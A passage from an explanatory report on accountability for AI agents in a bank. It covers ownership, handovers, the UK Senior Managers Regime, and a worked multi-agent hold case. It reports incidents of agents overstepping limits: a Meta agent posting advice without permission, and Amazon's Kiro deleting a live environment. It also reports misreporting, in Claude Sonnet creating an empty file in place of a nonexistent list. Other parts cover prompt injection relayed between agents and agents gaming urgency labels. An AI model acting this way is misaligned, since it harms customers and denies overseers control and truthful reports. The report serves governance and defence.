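2. Whoever gains from a risk should also bear its losses, since otherwise they will take too much of it.
3. The unit's managers can reduce the risk, because they can narrow the agent's job or stop using it.
4. A unit cannot give an explanation or lose a bonus. Only a person can, and if the duty falls on ten people, each will leave it to the others.
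5. A named manager in the unit must therefore answer for the agent.

The second premise is about incentives. Suppose the cards business wants to raise the refund cap from £50 to £500. This would save £60,000 a year in clerks' time but add £90,000 in wrong refunds, so the bank would lose £30,000 a year. If a central budget absorbs wrong refunds, cards gains £60,000 a year and has a reason to raise the cap. If cards pays for them, it will keep the cap at £50.

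That is a good reason to charge losses to the unit, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves discipline. A manager may profit from an agent that fails through no fault of hers. The case for disciplining her depends on the third premise, that she could have prevented the failure, and the main objections are all to that premise.

The head of card disputes can answer for an agent without seeing why its language model reads a letter as it does. Managers already answer for staff whose thoughts they cannot read and for suppliers whose factories they never visit. They rely on tests, limits and samples of the work, and can use all three for agents. An agent needs tighter limits than an employee, though, because an employee who is unsure will often ask and an agent is less likely to.

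The objection changes what the owner should answer for. She can answer for relying on the model given the evidence she had, but not for a hidden defect in it. If she launched the refund agent after it handled 300 test disputes without error, and kept the cap at £50, a rare misreading costs the bank money but gives it no grounds to discipline her. The bank would have grounds if she had launched the agent after only ten test disputes because she wanted it live by Friday.

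**She did not choose the platform.** This objection has some force when a bank bans every other tool and sets targets that staff can meet only with agents, because the owner then has little control over the choice. She still decides which work to give the agent, and the bank can inform that decision by having the platform team put its guarantees in writing. The team might guarantee that the £50 cap holds whatever the agent's instructions contain, and that the stop switch works within a minute. The head of the platform team then has to explain any failure of the cap, while the owner has to explain why she gave the agent a job that needed a guarantee the team had not made.

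A manager who takes over card disputes may object that she inherited the refund agent. She did not write its instructions, and the clerk who did may have left. This is the most serious of the objections, because she does have little control over the agent in her first weeks. The bank can answer it only by making the handover a definite event.

### Succession

Handovers will be frequent. If one owner in six changes jobs in a year, 500 of the bank's 3,000 agents need a new owner, or two every working day. An agent should therefore belong to a post, such as head of card disputes, with the registry showing who holds the post now. A workable handover has five steps:

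1. When the personnel system records a move, the platform lists the agents that belong to the post.
2. The departing owner writes down what each riskier agent is for, how it has failed before and what she checks by hand.
3. The second owner answers for the agents until the new manager takes over.
4. The new manager has 30 days to accept each agent, cut back what it may do or stop it.
5. If she does none of these, the platform takes away the agent's power to pay, send or change anything, after warning the owners of agents that depend on it.

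The four notions of responsibility also help with mistakes that predate the current manager. Suppose that in April a customer complains about a refund that the agent refused in January. The new manager must explain the refusal, because the duty to explain goes with the post and the customer has nobody else to ask. The bank pays, as it would have in January. It should not discipline her for a decision made before she arrived, but it could discipline her for not looking for a fault that she could have found during her 30 days.

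An owner can also have too many agents to know any of them. If 50 managers share the 3,000 agents equally, each has 60, and spending half an hour a month on each agent would take 30 hours. Few managers will do that, so most would be owners in name only. The bank could limit each manager to five of the 150 riskiest agents, which would require at least 30 owners, and not count meeting-notes agents toward the limit.

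### Duties that follow control

A common reply to the objections is that responsibility should follow control, so that each party answers for what it could have done differently. For the refund agent, this gives the following duties:

| Party | Duty | Would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Describe the agent's purpose honestly and test each edit | An edit that she hid or never tested |
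| User | Keep to the agent's purpose and check advice before acting on it | Acting on an answer she had reason to doubt |
| Business manager (owner) | Set the purpose and limits, read the results, stop the agent when they are bad | Why the agent was doing this job at all, and anything no other party has to explain |
| Platform team | Keep the caps, logs and stop switch working | A £500 payment that went through a £50 cap |
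| Central approver | Test what it undertook to test and record its doubts | A review that missed something it was meant to cover |
| Vendor | Give notice of new model versions and correct faults, as the contract requires | A change made without notice |

The last clause in the owner's row of the table is necessary because, without it, there could be nobody to explain the whole of a harm to which six parties each contributed a little. The owner explains how the pieces fitted together, even when someone else made the worst mistake. Serine gives the business a similar role, arguing that it can't pass its accountability to a vendor, a data science team or a policy document. Among other things, she would have the business settle in advance who decides, after a vendor's major update, whether the process still fits the risk the firm agreed to take.

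Holding people responsible only for what they control has two weaknesses. First, a cautious manager may try to control as little as possible, for example by never opening the results. The bank therefore has to hold her responsible for everything her post allowed her to control, whether or not she did. Second, an owner may have control only on paper. A simple test is whether she could stop the agent this afternoon without asking anyone. If she would need the platform team's agreement, or if her director would overrule her because the agent saves too much money, the registry names the wrong person.

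### Whether the approver shares responsibility

Suppose the agent-risk team approves the refund agent in May, and the agent pays 400 false claims in July. The cards business will point out that the team could have refused. A veto is a form of control, so by the reasoning in the table the team has some responsibility. This is true even if the team calls its decision a "non-objection", as long as the agent cannot launch without it.

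The argument against sharing the blame is that it would give both the business unit and the risk team worse incentives. The head of card disputes would check the agent less carefully, because she could say that the risk team had approved it. The risk team would have a reason to defend the agent, since a specialist who approved it in May and suspected a fault in June would have to report her own mistake as well as the agent's fault. The specialist would also learn to reject too many agents, because she would be blamed for each one that failed and get no credit for the ones that worked.

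The team should answer for its review, and the owner should answer for the agent. If the team agreed to test what happens when one customer files ten claims for £49 but never did, it has to explain why, and the specialist may face discipline. If it ran the test properly and fraudsters found another way in, it only has to show its work. The team therefore has to record what it tested, what it left out and which doubts it accepted, because nobody could later tell the two cases apart from a bare "approved".

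The division is harder to maintain once the team starts to help. A specialist who rewrites a paragraph of the refund agent's instructions to make them safer has become one of its builders, so a colleague should do the next review. Platform limits create the same problem on a larger scale. When the team writes the rule that blocks emails to outsiders, it is running a control on all 3,000 agents and is badly placed to judge whether that control works, so internal audit has to judge it. Serine wants auditors to trace real cases from input to action, checking whether the firm can identify the business owner, the reviewer, the escalation path and the reason for any override.

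### The UK Senior Managers Regime

In Britain, rules backed by law make named senior people at financial firms answer for what happens below them. Curvestone AI's *The Senior Managers Regime and AI* divides this regime into four parts. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, approves named people for senior management functions. A Statement of Responsibilities sets out what each person is responsible for. A duty of responsibility requires them to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in their area, and conduct rules govern their behaviour.

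Because the duty is to take reasonable steps, a failure does not by itself put a senior manager at fault. If the refund agent broke the rules on treating customers fairly, the FCA would ask what the executive in charge of cards had done to prevent it. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime never required senior managers to do everything themselves. But they must be able to show what steps they took. The head of card disputes probably ranks too low to hold one of the functions, so the bank needs both an owner who knows the agent and an executive who answers to the regulator for her area.

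Regulators have applied this to AI several times in 2026 without changing the rules. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and its sister regulator were not doing enough about AI's risks. The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Its report also quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for such harm, according to the software vendor Aveni.

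In July the FCA published the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance led by its executive director Sheldon Mills. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, set out its five levels of autonomy, to which the example bank's work can be matched:

| Level | Division of work | Case at the example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI assists on request | A clerk asks a chatbot to draft a letter |
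| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | A manager and an agent work out a campaign |
| Consultant | AI leads, a person guides | An agent investigates a dispute and a clerk steers it |
| Approver | AI prepares, a person signs off key steps | A clerk releases a £400 refund that the agent prepared |
| Observer | AI carries out approved actions, a person monitors | The refund agent pays up to £50 by itself |

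The review found that the regime still works well at the Operator, Collaborator and Consultant levels. It expected strain at the Approver and Observer levels, where people can't see how the AI reached a decision and its behaviour may drift over time. Both problems make it harder to identify the senior manager who is really in charge, and harder for that manager to prove she took reasonable steps. The agents that most concern a central risk function work at these levels. Even so, the review recommended no new senior management functions, and none of its respondents asked for a different model of accountability. The review suggested clearer guidance on reasonable steps and better tools for testing AI before and after launch.

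Kirk and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, advise that a firm is unlikely to satisfy the regime merely by asserting that a person remains in the loop. They say it should write down what that person is expected to do, when they can intervene and how they escalate a problem. The executive in charge of cards would have a fair case if she could produce the refund agent's test results, the enforced cap, the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and a record of what she did when that share fell.

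The FCA's more recent statements have added examples and reminders. On 19 October it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice. The law firm Latham & Watkins writes in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) that the collection covers governance and accountability, and that firms had found it hard to see how existing rules apply to new uses of AI. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

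On 24 November the FCA addressed agents specifically, reminding firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). Its main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investments at speed, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). The refund agent moves money, so the bank knows that its executives are answerable for it, but it has less guidance on how much checking would count as reasonable.

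UK ministers and regulators also want to halve the regime's regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust, an aim repeated in the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*. In its guidelines, Singapore's MAS likewise expects clear accountability at the top of firms.

### An agent's advice at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which follows a report by The Information. An employee acted on the advice, and for about two hours engineers could reach company and user data they were not cleared to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

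Accounts differ on some details. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, says the incident began with a routine query to the agent itself, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* treats much of the story as alleged. But Knowles reports that Meta confirmed the central facts: an internal agent gave faulty guidance, and an engineer who followed it exposed the data. Meta also said the data did not leak outside the company.

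If ITPro's version is right, the agent, the colleague who used it and the employee who took its advice all helped to cause the exposure. The employee opened the data using access he already had, so tighter limits on the agent's own permissions would not have prevented it. A rule that agents may not post without approval might have. The employee controlled the last step and would normally have to explain it. Whether he deserved discipline would depend on what he knew. He had less reason to doubt the answer if it looked like a colleague's than if it was labelled as machine-written.

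The owner of an agent that only gives advice may have more to answer for than she thinks. At the example bank, an agent that tells clerks how to change access settings could do as much damage as one that changes the settings itself. The agent's owner should make sure the clerks have a rule about which advice to check with a second person.

### Amazon and the meaning of "user error"

In mid-December 2025, Amazon engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a system that customers use. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. This account comes from The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times article, which cited four people familiar with the matter and reported at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

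Amazon disputes much of this. In a public reply, it said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It said the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business was entirely false. Earlier, in comments quoted in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Amazon had blamed user error "in both instances" and said that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both replies can be true if there was a second event that harmed no AWS service.

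Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Still, both may be right about what caused the deletion. Amazon does not deny in its reply that the tool deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account does not rule out an overly broad permission. The deletion required both an agent that chose it and a role that allowed it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The faulty role was dangerous whoever used it, but an engineer with the same role might not have decided to delete a working system.

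"User error" also leaves unclear who erred. It could mean the engineer who started Kiro, whoever set up the role, or the managers who let the tool work with such a role. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them. If a tool inherits all of its operator's permissions, it is fair to ask the operator why she used it for that task, but she probably did not decide that tools should inherit so much. In response, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, a change to the company's controls that suggests the problem was not just one careless user.

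Amazon says it reviews incidents, whatever their effect on customers, through a process called Correction of Error. Such reviews depend on honest accounts from the people involved, who will say less if each admission counts against them. After a wrong refund, the example bank should therefore find out what happened before it considers discipline. A manager who did not run the review should handle any discipline, and should act only if someone broke a known rule or hid a mistake.

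## When agents act across product lines

The example bank can review a wrong refund fairly easily, because one agent made the payment and one manager owns that agent. A harder case, also invented, involves agents from all three product lines.

A customer is three weeks from buying a house when she disputes a £6,000 card payment to a furniture shop. An agent in cards credits £6,000 to her current account while it investigates. Because the shop may turn out to be right, the cards agent asks an agent in current accounts to hold the same amount so that she can't spend it. Two days later, an agent in home loans makes a final check of her accounts, finds £6,000 on hold, treats this as a sign of financial difficulty and withdraws her mortgage offer. She has to take a more expensive mortgage from another lender. The bank pays her £18,000 in compensation: £12,000 for the extra interest, £4,500 for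 a second set of legal and survey fees, and £1,500 for the distress.

Every agent acted within its permissions. The cards agent could send requests to other agents, the current-accounts agent could place holds, and the home-loans agent could withdraw an offer if an applicant's circumstances had worsened. The central team had reviewed each agent fully, but separately. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

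Chains like this one are probably still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for their 2026 framework, and had not yet seen any organisation deliberately connect agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. However, they note that agents working for different people may already interact through shared documents, calendars and code. Reading a record that another agent has changed, as the home-loans agent does, is therefore closer to current practice than the cards agent's direct request.

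### Requests in free text

Suppose the cards agent wrote, "Please hold £6,000 on this account until the matter is resolved." The message didn't mention that the bank had just paid the money in or that the customer was the one complaining. The current-accounts agent recorded a hold for an "unresolved matter". The home-loans agent then assumed the hold was for an unpaid debt, the most common explanation in its own work.

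Reid and colleagues cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which poor coordination caused roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems. The figure doesn't show how often a chain of agents fails. In those coordination failures, agents acted against their stated reasoning, drifted away from the task, withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. The last two also occur in the invented case. The framework also quotes engineers at GitHub, who blame "missing structure, not model capability". If they are right, a form with a required field for the reason would help the bank more than a better language model.

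In another study that Reid and colleagues cite, one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

An entry in a shared system can mislead agents more than a message can, because it may not show what it was based on. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while the agents were organising an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly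 told them that it did not exist. Those models are old, but the hold could mislead in a similar way, because once it was on the customer's account, it looked like a fact about her finances.

### Authority borrowed from another agent

The cards agent has no permission to place a hold on a current account. It got the hold by asking an agent that has that permission, which complied because the request came from a colleague's agent. This is the confused deputy problem again, this time between two agents. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

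Nobody in the current accounts unit had agreed that the cards unit could freeze £6,000 of a customer's money. The cards unit gained that power when somebody connected the two units' agents, and a list of each agent's own permissions would not show it.

A fraudster could exploit the same connection by hiding an instruction in a letter to the cards agent. If that agent passed the instruction on, the current-accounts agent would receive it from a source it normally obeys. A risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions of this kind on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, but it doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

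The bank can close this gap by checking both the user and the agent at every step of the chain. When the request for a hold arrives, the current-accounts system should look up whether the disputes clerk who started the task is allowed to place a hold on a customer's money, and for how much. If she is not, the request fails, even if it comes from an agent the bank trusts.

### Data that reaches a line that may not use it

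The customer told the cards business about the furniture shop so that it could settle her dispute. Suppose the bank had promised to use those details only for that purpose. The hold resulted from the dispute, so the bank would have broken its promise when the home-loans agent used the hold in a lending decision, even though no agent opened a file it was forbidden to open.

Privacy instructions are a weak protection. Reid and colleagues report that in a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tests that involved summarising a meeting of several people, even when explicitly instructed to protect privacy. Newer models may do better, but Reid and colleagues also cite more recent work showing that models become much worse at withholding information as a conversation grows longer. A bank that tests its agents with single questions will therefore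 underestimate how much they leak.

A safer method is to keep the real data away from the agents so that they cannot leak it. The agents work with placeholders, such as a code that stands for the customer's date of birth, and separate software inserts the real value only if the recipient is allowed to have it.

Withholding data can also cause the misunderstanding that the bank wants to avoid. If the home-loans agent sees the hold but not the reason for it, it may guess wrongly again, but giving it the reason would reveal a dispute it doesn't need to know about. The current-accounts system can avoid both problems by sending home loans only a conclusion, for example that nothing on the account affects the customer's ability to repay. Thirteen banks took a similar approach in a 2025 trial run by the payment network Swift, which Reid and colleagues mention, and improved their fraud detection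 by sharing patterns without sharing customer data.

If a bank's home-loans line relies on the current-accounts system to select the information that matters to a lender, the two lines have to agree on the selection rule in advance, and a person has to be able to see the full record when a customer complains.

### Harm with no decisive step

It was reasonable for cards to protect £6,000 it might have to pay the shop, for current accounts to help a colleague, and for home loans to treat frozen money as a risk three weeks before lending a large sum. Yet the customer would have kept her offer if cards had given a reason, if current accounts had asked for one, or if home loans had called her.

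Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, meaning that the harm comes from many individually reasonable actions, no single one of which is decisive. They conclude that such a harm can only be attributed to the participating agents together. Better records help when nobody knows what happened or when a decisive step is hard to find in a long log, but in diffuse causation there is no decisive step to find.

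The three product lines aren't equally responsible. A withdrawn offer is harder to put right than a hold, and home loans could have checked its guess with one call. But an investigator who is told to find the faulty agent will be tempted to name one, and the bank may then repair that agent without changing the connections between the three.

### Tracing the chain

To reconstruct the case, the bank needs a log that all three lines share, with an entry for each handoff:

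| Agent | Acts for | Received | Inferred | Did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | A disputes clerk | The customer's complaint | The shop may be right | Credited £6,000 and requested a hold |
| Current accounts | The same clerk, through the cards agent | A request to hold £6,000 | Cards is entitled to ask | Placed the hold |
| Home loans | An underwriting manager | An account with £6,000 on hold | The customer can't pay a debt | Withdrew the offer |

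The platform should give the dispute a task number and attach it to every message and action that follows. That connects the first two rows of the table. The home-loans agent, however, was working on a different task, the final mortgage check, and nobody in cards had sent it anything. An investigator can connect its decision to the dispute only if the platform also attaches the dispute's task number to data, including the hold, and the home-loans agent logs which account entries it relied on.

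Each entry should name the person for whom the agent acted. If the second row named a shared service account instead, the agent's own identity would show the bank which agent froze the money, but not on whose authority. The entry should also name the agent's owner, who may be someone else. Here, the clerk started the task, but a manager in current accounts is responsible for the agent that placed the hold.

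The "Inferred" column follows a suggestion by Reid and colleagues to log how each agent interpreted what it received. Without this column, an investigator would see a hold and a withdrawn offer and have to guess how they were connected. Sure proposes that the record of each action also include the authority in force at the time, the policy version, and the evidence and its age. These details matter if the clerk's limit changed during the dispute, or if home loans relied on a hold that current accounts had already lifted. The proposal is one author's design, and he reports no trial of it.

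A model's stated inference may not be what produced its decision, so the bank should test it by replaying the step. Suppose investigators run the final mortgage check 20 times on the account as it stood, and the agent withdraws the offer 17 times. They then add the reason for the hold and run the check another 20 times, and the agent never withdraws the offer. This would show that the missing reason made the difference, but not who should have supplied it.

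### Five rules for who bears the loss

The bank owes the customer £18,000 whichever agent was at fault. It still has to decide which budget bears the loss, a separate matter from who must explain it and whether anyone deserves discipline. It could use one of five rules:

| Rule | Who bears the £18,000 | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The line that started the task pays | Cards | Making fewer requests and explaining them better |
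| The line whose system was changed at another line's request pays | Current accounts | Refusing requests, including useful ones |
| The line whose agent erred pays | Probably home loans, after an investigation | Testing one's own agents, and arguing about fault |
| One owner of the whole customer process pays | The executive in charge of house purchases | Testing the chain from end to end |
| A shared central account pays | The bank as a whole | Reporting faults openly, but doing little to prevent them |

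One reason to charge the line that started the task is that it seems easy to identify, because the log shows where a task number began. Another is that cards gained from the hold, which protected it from losing £6,000. But home loans started the final mortgage check itself, so the two lines could dispute which task caused the loss. Cards also could not have known that another line would read the hold. If cards always pays, home loans can make hasty checks at no cost to itself.

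Charging the line whose system was changed gives current accounts an incentive to guard its records. It would soon insist that every request include a reason. It might also turn down sensible holds, since it gains nothing when a hold protects cards but pays if the hold goes wrong. Without the words "at another line's request", the rule could also charge home loans, because the withdrawal changed the system where home loans keeps its offers.

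Charging the line whose agent erred seems fairest, but the lines will dispute whose agent that was. Here the best candidate is home loans, whose agent guessed when it could have asked. Home loans will argue that the fault lay with cards, which sent an incomplete request, or current accounts, which accepted it. If each of the three lines spends 40 hours on the dispute at £60 an hour, it costs £7,200, or 40% of the loss. The rule also favours a line that keeps poor logs, since nobody can prove that its agent erred. The bank would have to treat a missing log entry as evidence against the line that should have made it. Reid and colleagues recommend basing accountability on roles assigned in advance, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding a decisive actor afterwards.

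Under the fourth rule, one executive is responsible for everything that happens to a customer between the mortgage application and the day the customer gets the keys, whichever line's agents are involved. The executive bears the £18,000, and so has a reason, which no line manager has, to find out what else can affect an offer. But the executive also needs the power to change how cards and current accounts label a hold, or she will pay for faults she can't correct. Customer processes can also overlap, as this customer's card dispute and house purchase did, so the bank should charge the loss to the process in which the customer was harmed.

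A shared central account lets the bank pay the customer without waiting for the lines to settle their argument, and staff can admit mistakes without costing their own line money. Its weakness, as with a central budget for wrong refunds, is that a line no longer profits from preventing claims. Suppose a weekly check that costs home loans £5,000 a year would prevent one £18,000 claim every two years, saving £9,000 a year. If the three lines fund the central account equally, home loans gets only £3,000 of that saving, so it has no financial reason to run the check.

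The bank can combine the rules by paying the customer at once from the central account, then charging the process owner or, if there isn't one, the line whose agent took the last step before the harm. Here that is home loans, which took the step that was hardest to undo and could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Home loans can then recover part of the money from any line that broke an agreed rule. If the lines had agreed that every hold needs a reason, cards would have broken the agreement by leaving the reason out, and current accounts by accepting the request without one. Each might repay home loans £6,000, leaving home loans to bear the remaining £6,000.

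Charging the last line by default could make it too reluctant to act on holds. The home loans unit might tell its agent to ignore all holds, and the agent might then lend to someone who really can't repay. The bank should therefore track how often the agent refers cases to a person. A sudden drop to almost no referrals would be as worrying as a surge in withdrawn offers.

### How banks record losses that cross business lines

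Banks already record losses from operational failures, such as fraud, system faults and processing mistakes, because these losses can affect how much capital a bank must hold. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, the current international text, has applied since 1 January 2023 and requires a bank to group all operational losses with a common trigger or root cause into one loss event. One of its examples is a security breach that exposes customers' data and leads to fraud, for which the bank has to reimburse many customers. The bank needs to have a written policy for grouping losses, make sure it is understood across the firm, and share enough data between businesses to apply it.

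The grouping rule matters because a loss event counts towards a bank's average annual losses only if it costs at least €20,000 after subtracting recoveries such as insurance payments. At €1.15 to the pound, the £18,000 paid to the customer is €20,700, just enough to count. If the three lines each recorded a separate loss of £6,000 (€6,900), none would reach the threshold. The average would then leave out the whole loss, and the figures would not show that the three agents had failed together.

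Legal fees directly linked to the event count towards its cost, but money spent improving the system afterwards does not. Regulators may raise the threshold to €100,000 for larger banks, and for the smallest banks the loss data normally does not affect capital. Even if its regulator ignores an £18,000 loss, a bank should record it as one event, because separate records would hide the cause.

Grouping the losses doesn't determine which business line bears them. The current text requires criteria for assigning losses to types of event, such as external fraud or failed processing, but no longer requires criteria for assigning them to business lines. The Basel Committee's older *Advanced Measurement Approaches* let some banks calculate capital with their own models. These banks needed specific criteria for assigning a loss from an activity that spanned more than one business line, or from a central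 function such as the IT department. They also had to be able to divide capital between business lines in a way that encouraged each line to manage its risks better.

Even the older text favours none of the five rules, because it let banks choose their own criteria. It is also no longer in force, since the Basel Committee's *Definitions and application* records the removal of internal-model approaches from January 2023. It would not have covered the invented case anyway, because the 2019 version of the Committee's *Standardised approach* put current accounts, cards and home loans in the same one of its eight business lines, retail banking.

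The precedent is therefore an analogy, but it supports recording a loss with one cause as one event. It also supports writing down in advance how the bank will divide such losses. If managers choose a rule after the £18,000 is lost, each will favour one that charges the loss to somebody else.

### Agreements between product lines

The lines can also agree on how their agents deal with one another, which may prevent the loss. The first item is a fixed format for each kind of request. For a hold, the form might require:

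- the task number and the person for whom the agent is acting
- the account, the amount and the date on which the hold ends
- a reason, chosen from a fixed list
- the decisions in which other lines may and may not use the hold
- a person to ask

Reid and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an invented travel request. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. When the chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form instead, the departure airport field is empty, so the booking agent stops and asks.

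A form works only if both sides use its words the same way. In cards, "hold" might mean a precaution against a shop's claim, while in home loans it might mean that a creditor is pursuing the customer. Both agents could use the field correctly by their own line's definition and still misread each other's entries. The agreement therefore needs a short glossary, and a manager in each line should confirm that it matches how their staff use the words.

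Permissions should narrow at each handoff. Suppose the disputes clerk may hold up to £10,000 on any customer's account. The cards agent should receive authority to request only one £6,000 hold on one account until the dispute ends. The current-accounts agent should be able to place only that hold, and neither agent should be able to pass on more authority than it received.

As with a single agent, checking that authority once at the start is not enough. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, a manager mistakenly sets a purchasing agent's spending limit at $20,000, then lowers it to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. At the example bank, the authority for the hold should end when the dispute does, so if cards settles the dispute on Wednesday, home loans should not find the money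 still frozen on Friday.

Agents should be able to refuse requests from other product lines. The current-accounts agent should reject a request that comes without a reason, and the home-loans agent should be free to treat an unexplained hold as unknown and ask a person. The customer can spend the £6,000 while the request waits, so the agreement should specify what happens in the meantime. Cards might delay the credit, or a duty manager might decide within four hours. The lines should record each refusal and its reason, since a line could otherwise refuse requests to save itself work.

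The agreement can also delay actions that are hard to reverse. Reid and colleagues suggest waiting periods before transactions between organisations take effect. If the withdrawal of the mortgage offer had taken effect only after 48 hours, and the customer and the cards business had both been told immediately, one of them would probably have pointed out the mistake.

Finally, the lines should test the whole chain. If each of the three agents passes 99% of its own tests, multiplying the rates gives an estimated success rate of about 97% for the chain (0.99³), but the true rate could be far lower. The three agents in the invented case would all have passed their own tests, because placing a valid hold is correct and so is reacting to an unexplained one. A joint test would start with a disputed payment and end by checking what happened to the customer's mortgage.

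Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment and then making the test more realistic. Testers can delay a reply, remove an agent or feed in contradictory results to see whether the rest of the chain keeps the fault from spreading. They also have to run each test several times, as they would for a single agent.

The bank can't test every combination, because its 3,000 agents form about 4.5 million pairs. The registry's dependency graph shows which agents are connected, and the bank can start with chains that cross product lines and end in a decision about a customer. If there are 40 of these and each takes 30 hours to test, the work comes to 1,200 hours a year. That is about twice what the central team has to spare, so the product lines would have to run most of the tests.

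### When divisions behave like separate firms

Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems in which several organisations share a set of rules. They say an "organisation" can be any unit with its own governing authority, including a division or even a team, and that such units may have divergent interests. Departments of one bank may therefore need an agreement, even though the chief executive could tell them to cooperate.

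The example bank fits both descriptions. It is legally one firm, and its central team can stop any agent on the platform. But if each product line has its own budget, targets, data and logs, the home loans team knows little more about the cards agent than it would about a supplier's agent. The framework, the Australian AI Safety Institute's first report, is based on argument, existing research and consultations with firms. It does not measure how often divisions operate this separately.

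Agents from different product lines may use up a resource they share. Suppose the bank limits refunds by all its agents to a total of £5,000 a day, and a home-loans agent refunding valuation fees uses most of that by noon. Customers whose cards were charged twice then have to wait until the next day, although the home-loans agent did nothing wrong. In simulations cited by Reid and colleagues, language models with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource quickly, even though they could have made it last. Asking each line to show restraint is unlikely to work, because a line that holds back leaves more for the others. The bank could instead give each line its own share of the limit and release any unused money late in the day.

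Agents may also misstate what they need. If reviewers handle urgent requests first, an agent instructed to speed up mortgage offers may label every request urgent, even if its owner didn't intend this. The bank can discourage this by giving each product line a fixed number of urgent requests a week.

The comparison with separate firms is limited because the example bank can impose a format on all three lines through its platform without their consent, while two companies need a contract and may end up in court over a dispute. Reid and colleagues note that shared rules can come either from the participants or from a party that mediates between them, and a bank can use both. The lines should write the details because they know what a hold means in their own work. The central risk function should set minimum terms for every agreement, such as a task number, a shared log and the right to refuse.

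The central function also has to decide between the lines in some situations:

- Harm is still spreading. If the home-loans agent is withdrawing other offers because of holds, the central team should suspend its power to do so before anyone has agreed on the cause.
- A refusal leaves a customer exposed, and the two lines have missed the deadline for settling it.
- Two lines' rules conflict. Cards may require a hold in every dispute over £5,000, while home loans may forbid any new hold in the month before a customer completes a purchase.
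- The line that would have to pay for a safeguard is not the line that would benefit. Adding a reason to every hold might cost current accounts £8,000 and save home loans £9,000 a year.

In the last situation, the central function can require the safeguard, but it should not decide how the lines share the cost, because a risk team that makes business decisions loses some of its independence. An executive senior to all three lines should decide that, and should also settle any dispute over the £18,000 that the written rules leave open. If the central team helped cause the harm, for example by designing a hold form with no field for the reason, the same executive should take over, with advice from internal audit.
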